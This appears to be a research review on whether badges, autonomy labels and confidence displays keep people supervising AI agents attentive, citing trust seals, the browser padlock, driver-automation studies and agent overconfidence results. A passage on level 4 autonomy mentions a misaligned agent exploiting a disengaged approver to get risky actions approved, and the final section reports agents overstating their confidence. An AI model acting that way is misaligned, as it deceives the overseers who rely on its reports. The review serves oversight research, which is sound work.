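Certification of AI agents is too new to show what happens once a mark is worth money and most people have seen it. Older trust marks have reached that stage, with mixed results. Websites with one well-known seal were more often untrustworthy than websites without it, and most people misunderstood the browser padlock. These marks were meant for people deciding whether to trust a site or program, so they are only indirect evidence about the vigilance of people supervising AI agents. They are better evidence of how reliable a badge can be once vendors compete for it.

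### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their sign-up and checkout pages. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared the safety ratings of sites with and without such seals among about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. Its software entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

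| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

One site with the TRUSTe seal offered "free" gifts, and signing up for them brought 485 emails a week. Sites with the seal still tended to be less trustworthy when Edelman accounted for popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

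Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. When customers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, a lenient seal is worth most to the bad ones. A shop that people already trust gains little from it, while a dubious shop gains customers it would otherwise have lost. By Bayes' rule, a seal should make a visitor more confident only if:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have had reason to be more careful on seeing the seal.

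TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and certified sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked two certificates in ten years and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before being certified. Even if true, this doesn't contradict Edelman, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still attract sites that are worse than average. TRUSTe's rules also didn't limit how many emails a site sent or what software it offered, so some of the 50 sites may have followed every rule. Edelman argues that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good business practices, regardless of what the rules covered.

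The seal became less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour. If customers are slow to notice such a decline, dubious sites can benefit from the reputation the first members built. The record of the first certified AI agents may therefore be a poor guide to agents certified five years later.

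BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, and its members did better, but the evidence for its seal is thin. Three of its members were untrustworthy. If members had been no better than other sites, the expected number would have been about seven, and three or fewer would have occurred by chance about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, members were estimated to be less trustworthy than other sites, though the difference was not statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants.

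An agent certificate that requires outside testing, as AIUC-1 does, is harder for a bad vendor to obtain than TRUSTe's seal was. But certifiers paid by the vendors they assess have the same reason to be lenient that TRUSTe had.

### The browser padlock

Browsers have displayed a padlock since the 1990s to show that the connection to a website is encrypted. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading or altering what passes through the connection, but the site's owner may still be a criminal.

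*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) reports a laboratory test in which 67 customers of one bank were asked to do some online banking, some with their own accounts and others playing a role. The researchers removed the padlock and the "https" from the address bar. All 63 people whose behaviour they could verify still entered their passwords, including 27 who were using their own accounts.

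Next, the researchers removed a picture that each customer had chosen for recognising the bank's real site, and 58 of 60 people still logged in. Finally, they replaced the login page with a full-page warning, and 27 of 57 people stopped. People with their own money at stake were less likely to continue past the warning (eight of 22) than role-players (22 of 35). At least one person continued despite the warning because the familiar picture then appeared, so a reassuring mark can undermine a warning.

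Most participants were students, and everyone saw the clues in the same order, so the test can't show exactly how much better a warning works than a missing mark. But it suggests that removing a mark is a poor way to alert people. If the vendor of a coding agent lost its certificate and the word "Certified" vanished from the panel, the developer might not notice.

People do respond to the padlock when asked to think about trust. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a survey in which 1,880 Chrome users judged pictures of an unfamiliar online shop. 74% said they would probably continue with their order when the address bar showed a padlock, compared with 50% when it showed no icon.

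The survey and laboratory results may differ because the bank customers were busy with tasks on a site they knew, and nearly all of them would have logged in with or without a padlock. The survey respondents were considering an unfamiliar shop, and the question drew their attention to its security. A developer who is answering messages while an agent runs is more like the bank customers. The survey is probably a better guide to how the same developer would behave when choosing a new agent.

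Only 11% of the survey's respondents understood that the padlock referred to the connection and nothing else. Another 59% thought it guaranteed other things as well, and 30% didn't associate it with the connection at all. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* describes a separate study in which 5% of UK adults understood the padlock.

This misunderstanding matters because criminals can get a padlock too. Slides by von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a finding from early 2021 that 82.7% of phishing attacks, which use fake sites to steal passwords, had the certificates that produce a padlock. Their paper describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of encryption. That experiment comes closer than any other padlock research to showing that a mark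 makes people miss a danger.

Survey respondents became more willing to continue with their order after seeing the more detailed panel that opens from the browser's security icon, which labeled the connection secure. Many found the certificate information helpful but didn't understand it well. A page of audit details linked from an agent's badge could similarly reassure people who can't interpret it.

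### Why Chrome removed its marks

A website could get an "extended validation" certificate by paying a higher fee and going through a longer identity check, and browsers would then display the owner's legal name beside the address. The name was supposed to help people recognise impostors. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google tested whether it did by hiding the name from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and comparing them with another 1% who could see it.

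The experiment measured how often people left a page, submitted a form, let the browser fill in card details or downloaded a file. Most of these behaviours didn't change. The main difference was that people who saw the name were more likely to open the panel with details about the site. The experiment used genuine websites, so it couldn't count how many people fell for fake ones. But if people had relied on the name, some should have hesitated when it disappeared.

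In August 2019, Google announced that Chrome would move the name into that panel (The Register, 2019). One reason, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, was that the name protects people only if they make safer choices when it is missing, and they don't seem to. Chromium also said that some of the names were confusing. The finance site mint.com, for example, appeared under the legal name "Intuit Inc."

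In 2023, Google replaced Chrome's padlock, which marked encrypted connections, with a neutral settings icon. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), only 14% of the top million sites supported encrypted connections in 2013, but ten years later over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were encrypted. Most pages therefore showed the padlock, and so did nearly all phishing sites. Google kept the warning for unencrypted pages. In an earlier trial of a neutral icon, people opened the site controls more often than before.

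If nearly every agent becomes certified, a "Certified" label will be about as uninformative as the browser padlock was. Supervisors would then learn more from a mark on agents whose certificates have lapsed.

### Check marks on accounts

Twitter originally gave its blue check mark to accounts of public interest after confirming who owned them. The mark did not mean that their posts were accurate. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (2019), Vaidya and colleagues tested whether people took it as a sign of accuracy. In two online studies with 748 and 2,041 participants, the mark had no significant effect on whether people would share a post from an unfamiliar account or act on it. So people don't always read a mark too broadly, and the padlock's history may not apply to marks with a simpler meaning.

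After Twitter became X, people could buy the check mark. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists the misleading check mark as the first breach. The other two concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so the fine doesn't measure how much harm the mark did.

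The European Commission found that X's paid mark did not confirm who held an account, and concluded that this exposed people to scams and impersonation, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to verify users, according to the Polish regulator UKE's notice, *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). X broke the law by displaying a mark that suggested it had verified them. The decision is a legal judgement about deception and doesn't show how many people believed the mark.

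X also changed what the mark meant while keeping its familiar look. An agent marketplace could likewise keep its badge but start awarding it for a subscription instead of an outside audit. Supervisors who had learned the old meaning would have no reason to check whether it had changed.

### Badged software that proved harmful

Browser extensions resemble agents more closely than websites do, because people install them once and they keep running. In July 2025 Koi Security reported that 18 Chrome and Edge extensions, with about 2.3 million users between them, tracked the pages people visited. One of them, a colour picker with a verified badge, had been harmless until an update added the tracking.

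That December, Koi reported on Urban VPN Proxy, an extension with about six million Chrome users and Google's "Featured" badge. Since an update in July, it had been collecting people's conversations with AI assistants. In both cases the badge stayed after the software changed.

Attackers can also forge a badge. In 2025 OX Security showed that a malicious add-on for several popular code editors could display the symbol of a verified one. This worked for add-ons installed from outside the official store, where a developer might rely on the symbol for reassurance.

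These reports show that attackers can benefit from a badge after the check behind it is out of date. The danger is greater for agents if a badge also loosens approval requirements, because a harmful update to a verified skill would then have the skill's existing permissions as well as its reputation. The reports don't show how many people installed the software because of its badge, or how often badged software is harmful compared with other software.

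### What people infer from a missing mark

When only some items have a mark, people also draw conclusions about the items without one. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) tested this with news headlines. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made people believe those headlines less. But people rated false headlines without a warning as more accurate than a control group did, apparently because they assumed that fact-checkers had found nothing wrong with them. A second experiment found the same pattern in which headlines people would consider sharing.

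The effect disappeared, and even slightly reversed, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. People could then see that a headline with no mark might be unchecked.

A warning on some of a coding agent's commands could likewise make the others look safe, even if the warning software never checked them. A trust badge on some agents should instead make the others look worse, as de Almeida and colleagues found with labelled AI systems. A missing badge is harder to interpret when a vendor gets only its main agent certified. Its other agents might have failed, nobody might have assessed them, or the vendor might not have wanted to pay for more certifications.

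### A simulated market of good and bad AI systems

Even an imperfect label can help people choose. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

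Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was always high for good systems but also high for a third of the lemons. This resembles a certificate based on a test that some bad agents pass. If λ is the share of lemons, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with a high label is good:

P(good | high label) = (1 − λ) / [(1 − λ) + λ/3]

The table shows the implications for the three markets. Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

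| Lemons out of ten | System chosen at random is right | System with a high label is right | Best choice with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Delegate |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Delegate |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | Answer yourself |

So the label should have changed which system people chose and, in the middle market, whether they delegated at all. People with labels did choose lemons less often in every market, but they delegated about as often as people without labels. They got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when the market had three lemons and 0.8 more when it had six, but had no significant gain when it had nine.

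Labels helped people in these two conditions pick a system. But even when nine out of ten systems were lemons, people still delegated about a third of their decisions, although the typical participant would have done better alone.

Another group of 30 people saw labels that identified with certainty the one good system among nine lemons. These people delegated only 58% of decisions to it, although it was right far more often than they were likely to be. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. Accurate information about quality therefore did not correct either over-reliance or under-reliance.

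A company choosing between coding agents faces a similar problem, so an honest certificate could help it choose. But participants couldn't inspect a system's answer before accepting it, so the experiment measured whether people would delegate to a system, not whether they would check its work.

### Shoppers decide once, supervisors keep watching

The lessons about who obtains a mark apply fairly directly to agents. Agent vendors, like website operators, know more about their products than buyers do, so a badge with lenient standards risks the same adverse selection, regardless of what a supervisor does after the purchase.

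The lessons about behaviour apply less well to AI agents. A shopper who trusts a seal decides once, and may never learn what the shop did with their email address. Someone supervising an agent has to decide again with each action the agent takes, and can often open the log or inspect the changed file. The supervisor therefore has many chances to discover that a badge is misleading, but the badge can also discourage a check each time.

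A supervisor who sees the same badge on a panel every day may also stop noticing it, as the bank customers failed to notice the missing padlock. The badge would then have little direct effect on vigilance, though any approval requirements the supervisor had relaxed because of it would stay relaxed.

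## Do displays of the autonomy level keep supervisors attentive?

The sign "Runs without asking" can give a supervisor a reason to watch the agent, because no permission prompt will come before a bad command, or a reason to look away, because somebody has decided that the agent can work alone.

Researchers have studied this question for longer in partly automated cars. The results suggest that names and displays affect what drivers expect of a car, but there is little sign that they keep drivers attentive for long. This evidence is indirect because a driver watches one continuous scene and may die after missing something, whereas a developer supervising an agent checks separate actions and usually risks only data or money.

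### Mistaking what the system is handling

Mode confusion occurs when a person misjudges what a system is currently handling. *Adaptive automation*, a driving study, describes the simplest case, in which the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. A developer might think a coding agent will ask before deleting files when a colleague has switched off the prompts. The opposite mistake is less harmful. A developer who thinks the prompts are off goes to lunch expecting the work to be finished, and returns to find the agent still waiting for approval.

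In aviation, such mistakes have killed people. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an Eastern Airlines crew who were so absorbed by a light in the cockpit that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. Before another crash, at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots selected the wrong unit for their descent, and the plane came down far more steeply than they intended. The unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display.

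A mode display is meant to prevent this by showing which functions are active, so people know which part of the task is theirs. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) divides mode awareness into knowing how the available modes work and knowing which one is active now. A display of the current mode helps only people who look at it and already understand the modes.

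Many drivers don't understand the modes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. A steering-wheel icon was green while the car was steering itself and grey when road conditions made automatic steering inactive. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), most people without training struggled to tell when automatic steering was inactive. A short introduction to the icons helped many volunteers, but they often still couldn't explain why the car had stopped steering. The volunteers only had to watch videos and answer questions, so people who are also driving may do worse.

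Supervisors may also not look at the display. In *Adaptive automation*, a status bar on the dashboard showed whether the automation was on, but drivers who were busy changing a CD had difficulty knowing whether it had taken over. A developer answering messages in another window can't see the agent's panel.

Sounds and vibrations can reach people who are looking elsewhere. Monsaingeon and colleagues had 40 people use a driving simulator over three weeks, with either a basic visual display or one that added sounds, vibrations and a sign that the automation was approaching its limits. The richer display improved attention and awareness of the automation's mode in some situations. People also learned more about the automation, but this didn't necessarily make them drive better when it stopped working. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the sounds and vibrations from that of the information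 about limits.

### What drivers infer from a name

A product's name is often the first sign people see of its autonomy level. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about what they thought was safe to do while using a partly automated system. Each driver heard two of five real product names, without the car brand or a description. All five systems required the driver to stay attentive.

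IIHS reports that 48% of people asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four system names. Six percent thought it would be fine to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. These answers poorly matched how the systems worked. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, while Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five that monitored the driver's gaze instead of checking for hands on the wheel.

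Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so the survey can't separate the word's ordinary meaning from what they had learned from the news. It also measured beliefs about safety, and few respondents had driven a car with such a system.

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), a road experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, came closer to measuring behaviour. In it, 90 people drove the same Cadillac, with its logos covered, for about 31 miles on a motorway. Half had learned about the car's driving system under the name "AutonoDrive", from materials that emphasised its capabilities and the driver's convenience. The others had learned about it as "DriveAssist", from materials that emphasised its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and contained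 the same safety information.

| Measure | "AutonoDrive" | "DriveAssist" |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 81% | 61% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all sampled stretches | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all sampled stretches | 70% | 54% |
| Drivers who took over five seconds to retake control | 23% | 6% |
| Drivers who knew afterwards that the system didn't respond to cars beside them | 44% | 84% |

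Before the drive, all but two of the 90 participants correctly answered that they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over. Yet the AutonoDrive group was more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using the system. Asking supervisors whether they understand their role is therefore a weak test of an autonomy indicator, because people can give the right answer and still differ in what they are willing to do.

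The figures for hands and feet are weaker evidence about vigilance than they seem. This car allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel as long as they watched the road, and Singer and Jenness recorded where drivers had their hands and feet, not where they looked. The difference in slow responses is more worrying, but it may be due to chance, because the two groups didn't differ significantly in the planned comparison, which counted responses slower than four seconds. A researcher also sat beside each driver and told drivers to take the wheel if they were slow to respond.

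The name changed together with the rest of the materials, so its own effect is unknown. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group still overestimated the system more often. People may therefore overestimate a system even when they notice that its label exaggerates.

### Attention after weeks of use

Driving the Cadillac made people more confident in it, sometimes wrongly. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group believed the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards 62% believed this, although the belief was false and they had seen little that could confirm it. The AutonoDrive group had started more confident about all eight possible collisions in the questionnaire, but by the end the groups differed significantly on only three. The gap narrowed mainly because the DriveAssist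 group became more confident, so the cautious introduction lost some of its effect within about half an hour.

Singer and Jenness also describe a study in which 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. People tended to forget the limitations taught in training if they never encountered them on the road. A developer who has read that an agent is weak at database work may likewise forget the warning after a month of using it on web pages.

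Longer studies recorded people driving borrowed cars. In one, ten people drove a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system controls steering and speed but requires hands on the wheel. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures come from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), as corrected after the institute found errors in how it had coded the video. With only ten drivers, the exact ratios are unreliable.

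IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports a later study of 29 people with the same model of car. All three groups, which had different versions of the software, ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, whose cars had updated attention reminders, did not become more distracted, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. Drivers chose when to switch the system on. If some did so because they wanted to eat or use a phone, the comparison overstates the system's effect.

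The same page describes 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month, together covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. When the car didn't detect their hands, it displayed a hands-on-wheel icon and a message asking them to turn the wheel slightly, followed by stronger warnings if they didn't respond. They received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalation to stronger warnings fell by 64%.

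These drivers looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often around the time of the reminders, even as they responded to the reminders faster. They had learned what it took to stop the warning, so response time alone would have suggested that they were improving. Supervisors of an AI agent could form a similar habit if they can satisfy every prompt with one click.

In these month-long studies, telling drivers what to do and checking for a token response didn't keep their eyes on the road. The studies had no comparison group with a different display, so they can't show whether the drivers would have been even less attentive without the reminders.

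Experience can also teach people where to intervene. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". They described taking control when they expected a failure or thought the car couldn't handle the weather or the road. These users hadn't simply accepted what the names suggested. But Nordhoff recruited them largely from online communities of Tesla enthusiasts, who may know the system better than most drivers, and they could recall only the problems they had noticed.

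### California's case against "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Tesla to an administrative court over its advertising of these systems. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" to avoid suspension of the sales licence.

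California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) confirms that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its licences. Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

A week later, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order. In a separate private case, an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

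The DMV's decision was about whether the advertising was misleading, not whether the names made drivers less attentive. The DMV's announcements also don't show whether drivers became more attentive when the names changed.

### What the system can do and what the person must do

The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" describes what the car can do and, in brackets, what the driver must do. A label for a coding agent could likewise describe the agent's capability, such as "Level 4 autonomy", or the supervisor's task, such as "Read every database command". A supervisor who sees only the capability label has to work out what they need to do.

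The closest experiment compared types of training. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman et al., 2024), people used driver assistance in a simulator that also monitored their attention. One group had learned about the system's limitations, another had learned about the driver's responsibilities, and a third had no training.

DeGuzman and colleagues counted glances of at least three seconds at another task. When nothing on the road hinted at trouble ahead, the responsibility group took fewer of these glances than either of the other groups. The responsibility group and the untrained group also took over faster than the group that had studied limitations. Some drivers in that last group may have lost time trying to decide whether the situation was one they had been warned about, but this is only a guess.

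An earlier comparison, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), found no such advantage. The two kinds of training led to similar knowledge and similar intentions to rely on the system, but the difference appeared when people had to drive.

The simulator result seems to conflict with Bagheri and Jamieson's finding that people caught more failures when they knew in which contexts automation was less reliable. The number of limitations may explain the difference. DeGuzman (2023) argues that drivers would have too many limitations to learn and remember, whereas a laboratory task can have a simple pattern of failures. It is worth telling supervisors that an agent fails mostly on database work, but if an agent has forty known weaknesses, an instruction about what to check may be more useful than the full list.

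These results concern training and may not carry over to a display. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, studied displays with meaningful system names and written reminders of the driver's responsibility, with the stated aim of improving drivers' understanding of their role. It seems worth measuring attention too, since nearly everyone in the AAA Foundation's experiment already understood their role.

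### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper treats this as a design choice separate from capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. It names its five levels of autonomy after the user's role.

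| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is blocked or needs approval for a consequential action |
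| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or shut it off |

At level 3, an agent writing a report might ask what the user wants the report to look like. At level 4, it would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it. The user has a say both times, but confirming a format takes less thought than describing one.

Naming levels after the user's role gives supervisors a better idea of what they must do, but not of how carefully to do it. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep level 4 approvers from approving requests without scrutiny, and how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting a disengaged user to get risky actions approved. They also note that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. If a level 4 coding agent hasn't asked for approval all morning, it may have done nothing dangerous, or it may have deleted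 the backups without classifying that as consequential.

Other researchers have begun to use the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for sorting companies' internal agents by risk, and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists them beside a scale based on the AI's role, on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues' levels describe the human's role, with "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3. The label itself could therefore cause mode confusion, since a supervisor who sees "Level 3: Consultant" could reasonably conclude that the agent only gives advice when it is actually leading the work.

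Even an established scale leaves out things a supervisor needs to know. Autopilot and Super Cruise are both Level 2 on the standard scale for driving automation, but Singer and Jenness note that Autopilot required occasional steering input while Super Cruise tracked the driver's gaze. An AI agent's autonomy level could hide similar differences.

### Certificates for a level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent to an outside body along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate could go out of date if the agent gained a new tool, and the developer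 would then have to renew it.

Such a certificate would be more specific than the word "Certified" because it would limit what the agent does without its user. For example, a guarantee that an agent stays at level 3 could support an argument that it will consult someone before acting in a high-stakes setting. But the certificate is intended for developers, auditors and other agents. A supervisor who saw "certified for level 4" on a panel could mistake it for a quality rating of four out of five, although a higher level means less human involvement.

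The proposed method of measuring autonomy could encourage that reading. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it reached a chosen success rate. The less help it needed, the higher its level. If the required rate were 95%, an agent could reach level 5 while failing at one task in 20, however much damage those failures did. The help an agent needs to reach the required rate may be much less than the checking a supervisor needs to do to catch its worst mistakes.

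Feng and colleagues offer the levels as a framework and report no experiment on how supervisors respond to seeing a level displayed. Such an experiment would have to keep the agent and its permissions the same for everyone, because moving a real agent to level 4 changes the number of prompts as well as the label. One group of developers could see "Level 4", another "Approver", a third "Nobody checks the steps between approvals", and a fourth no label. Researchers could plant faults between the approvals and count how many each group found.

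## Do live confidence displays and warnings work better than a fixed badge?

A live confidence display changes from one action to the next, so unlike a fixed badge, it can show the supervisor which actions most need reading. Such displays have helped pilots and drivers when the confidence shown matched the real risk, but the confidence that AI agents report has often been a poor guide to that risk. General warnings have much the same weakness as badges, because they don't show which actions most need reading.

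### Pilots and drivers who saw a system's confidence

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a computer aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft in flight. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

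The pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. This comes close to comparing a live display with an accurate fixed badge, because both groups had information about the aid's reliability but only one had it case by case. However, the pilots could also see whether their response was working, whereas a developer who approves a bad database command may see nothing wrong for weeks.

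Helldin and colleagues found a similar benefit in cars in 2013, using seven bars on the instrument panel to show drivers how uncertain the automation was. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars could look away from the road and do other things for longer than drivers without them, yet took over faster when they had to. A good status display should achieve this combination of less monitoring and better preparation.

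Kunze and colleagues' own experiment had a less favourable result. In a simulator, 34 people did a search task on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes. One group saw a stylised heartbeat on the dashboard that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog thickened, because fog interferes with the car's sensors. In the thickest fog, the car prompted everyone to take over, with a stopped vehicle seven seconds ahead.

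Both groups of drivers could see the fog, but only the group with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as the fog thickened. Before the takeover, the share of time these drivers spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points when the fog came down, while the other group's share didn't change significantly. The heartbeat group's minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for the other group.

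The display also took up attention. Drivers who had it completed fewer search tasks, even when it showed the lowest uncertainty, and reported more effort. Before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their looking time on the heartbeat. Whether a live display saves or uses up attention may therefore depend on its design and on what else people are doing.

The heartbeat was also an ideal signal, because the researchers tied it to the fog and placed the only failure where the fog was thickest. A real agent has to base its confidence on less dependable information.

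### Why a changing display can do what a badge cannot

Kunze and colleagues explain the benefit using Lee and See's concept of resolution, which is separate from calibration and describes how well a person's trust distinguishes situations where the system is more capable from those where it is less capable. A driver who trusts a car equally in sunshine and fog may have about the right level of trust on average, but that trust has no resolution. A badge can make a supervisor's average trust in an agent more accurate, but it can't help them tell which of the agent's actions deserve more trust.

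A live display can work better than a fixed badge if it adds evidence about each action. Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a confidence score separates good actions from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good action has a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A score that always ranks good actions above faulty ones has an AUROC of 1, and a score that does no better than chance has 0.5. A fixed badge has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every action the same mark.

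Suppose again that a coding agent takes 200 actions, four of them faulty, and the developer has time to read 50. This time the developer starts with the actions that have the lowest confidence. If the scores of good and faulty actions form two bell curves of equal width, the developer can expect to read the following share of the faults:

| AUROC of the display | Share of faults among the 50 actions read |
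|---|---|
| 0.50 (a fixed badge) | 25% |
| 0.58 | 35% |
| 0.68 | 49% |
| 0.85 | 78% |

The figures must also be right on average if the developer uses them to decide when to stop reading. Skipping everything above 95% is a mistake if only 60% of those actions are sound. Being right on average is a separate requirement from ranking actions by risk. An agent that succeeds on 98% of its actions and shows "98%" beside every one is right on average, but its scores don't help the developer choose what to read, and rescaling them won't change that. Another agent's scores may all be 30 points too high and still put the riskiest actions at the bottom. Engineers can correct those scores by comparing them with the agent's past record.

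An inaccurate decision aid can be worse than no aid. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions, some with a decision aid and some without. Accurate information helped pilots handle the ice, but those given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The harm was particularly large when the aid told pilots what to do. By analogy, a high confidence score beside a wrong command could leave a developer worse off than no score.

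### Does an agent's confidence match its success?

The evidence from early 2026 is discouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three AI models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance it was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
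|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

These estimates fail both requirements because they are far too high and barely separate correct solutions from failed ones. Estimates made before the agent had written any code separated them slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the estimate. When they instructed the reviewing agent to look for bugs, the share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%.

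They also collected estimates while the agents worked, which is what a live display would show. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, but it fell by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed. A developer watching that figure would have become worried about nearly every task. Newer models have replaced all three models, so these results may not describe current agents.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that stated confidence exceeds the actual success rate with all three methods it compares. One possible reason, it suggests, is that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to rather than criticise it. The paper gives more support to using the scores for ranking, but warns against reading them as probabilities without rescaling.

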